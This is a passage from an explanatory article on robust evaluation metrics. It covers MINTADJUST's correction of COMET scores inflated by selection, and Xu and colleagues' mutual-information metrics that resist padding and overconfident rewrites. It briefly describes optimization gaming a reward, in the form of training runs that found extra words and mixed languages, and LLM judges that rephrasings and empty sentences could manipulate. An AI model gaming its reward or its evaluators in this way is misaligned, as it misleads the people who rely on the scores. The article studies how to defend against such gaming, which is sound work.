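Evidence that quality rose comes from a judge model and from human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash, which saw the reference translations, rated outputs in over 1,400 language directions, and its average rating rose from 57.3 before training to 67.0 after. Human annotators compared the original and trained models' translations without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, with 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 10%, with 39%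 ties. The human comparison covers only two of the more than 1,400 directions, but both show a clear gain.

Each training run was a new search against the latest reward, which is why the extra words and mixed languages were discovered. The word-alignment term would probably still do little about some errors, such as a wrong year, because an aligner that works by similarity is likely to link "1970" with "1980".

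### Predicting what an inflated score should have been

Evaluators often receive outputs from a system that already used a metric, and they cannot change how the system was built. Pombal and colleagues designed MINTADJUST for this case. It replaces the affected metric's scores with predictions based on other metrics.

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use the affected metric, such as the same model with greedy decoding.
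2. Score them with the affected metric, here COMET, and with several others.
3. Train a program to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
4. Use the predictions instead of the real COMET scores when comparing systems.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but the translation's other scores normally go with a COMET score of 84, the adjusted score is 84. The method needs no human ratings.

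The other metrics partly share COMET's errors, so their scores are inflated too. In the made-up pool, the selected output is really 0.11 worse than the greedy one, but the first metric scores it 0.96 higher. Suppose we predict the first metric's score from a second metric that shares half its error variance, and the greedy outputs used for training vary as much as the samples in the pool. The predicted lead is then 0.27, which is much smaller but still favors the worse output. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that using many different metrics will reduce it.

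They tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, where Tower-v2 had used COMET to select its outputs. The table shows how well each method agreed with human ratings in comparisons between Tower-v2 and its rivals, with 1 being perfect agreement. AutoRank is the combination of metrics that the organisers used for their preliminary ranking.

| Method | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
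| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The adjustment made no difference against all rivals taken together, but results improved slightly, by 0.007, against the strongest ones, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding which system is best.

The choice of metrics and training translations mattered more than the adjustment itself. With only reference-based metrics as inputs and translations from all the other systems as training data, agreement over all rivals rose to 0.8656. With only lexical metrics and greedy Tower-v2 translations, it fell to 0.6074. But Pombal and colleagues compared 18 versions of MINTADJUST on the same test data, and 0.8656 was the best result, so the method might do less well on new data. All of these results concern one system that had used one metric and had not been optimized against the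 adjusted scores.

### Subtracting the score for an unrelated reference

The hotel review and the hub text scored well with almost any reference. A metric could therefore score an output twice, once against its own reference and once against the reference for an unrelated task, and subtract the second score from the first. A text that scores equally well against both would get about zero.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed metrics of this kind from information theory in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. Mutual information measures how much one text reveals about another. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting an output without consulting the reference or the task again cannot increase its mutual information with the reference. A perfect measure of mutual information would therefore not reward padding or a more confident tone.

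Real metrics only estimate mutual information. Suppose the expected score S is never more than ε away from the true value I, either for the original output X or for a rewritten version σ(X). With Y as the reference,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(\sigma(X),Y)]\le I(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\le I(X;Y)+\varepsilon\le \mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon$$

Rewriting can therefore raise the expected score by at most 2ε. This guarantee is weak when ε is large, and a language model's estimates are most likely to be poor on strange texts, which a search tends to find. Xu and colleagues make the same reservation.

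Their best metric splits the correct reference and an unrelated one into individual statements. A language model then judges whether the output supports each statement. The score is the support for the correct reference's statements minus the support for the unrelated reference's statements.

They tested it on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some tests changed an output in ways that should not raise its score, such as rephrasing it, adding empty sentences or making its claims more extreme. Others removed information, which should lower the score. The table shows the number of failures and the range of correlations with human ratings on four datasets.

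| Metric | Score rose after a manipulation (30 tests) | Score did not fall after information was lost (37 tests) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| GEM, based on word probabilities | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Mutual information, single statements | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

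The judges agreed most closely with people and were the easiest to manipulate. A metric's design seems to matter more than the underlying model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as an ordinary judge and none as part of the mutual-information metrics.

A metric passed a manipulation test if its score did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so a noisy or insensitive metric could pass easily. The whole-text version probably benefited from this, since it also failed to react to 15 of the 37 losses of information. The statement version reacted to most of them, which makes its perfect record on the manipulation tests more convincing. But it agreed with human ratings much less than the judges did on three of the four datasets.

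Xu and colleagues chose all the manipulations in advance. They recommend that future tests let an adversary search for changes that raise the score, since a model trained against the metric might find new manipulations. They did not test translation. A translation into the wrong language can carry the same information as one into the right language, so a score based on information alone might hardly fall. The metric would need a separate language check like the one Liu and colleagues added to their reward.
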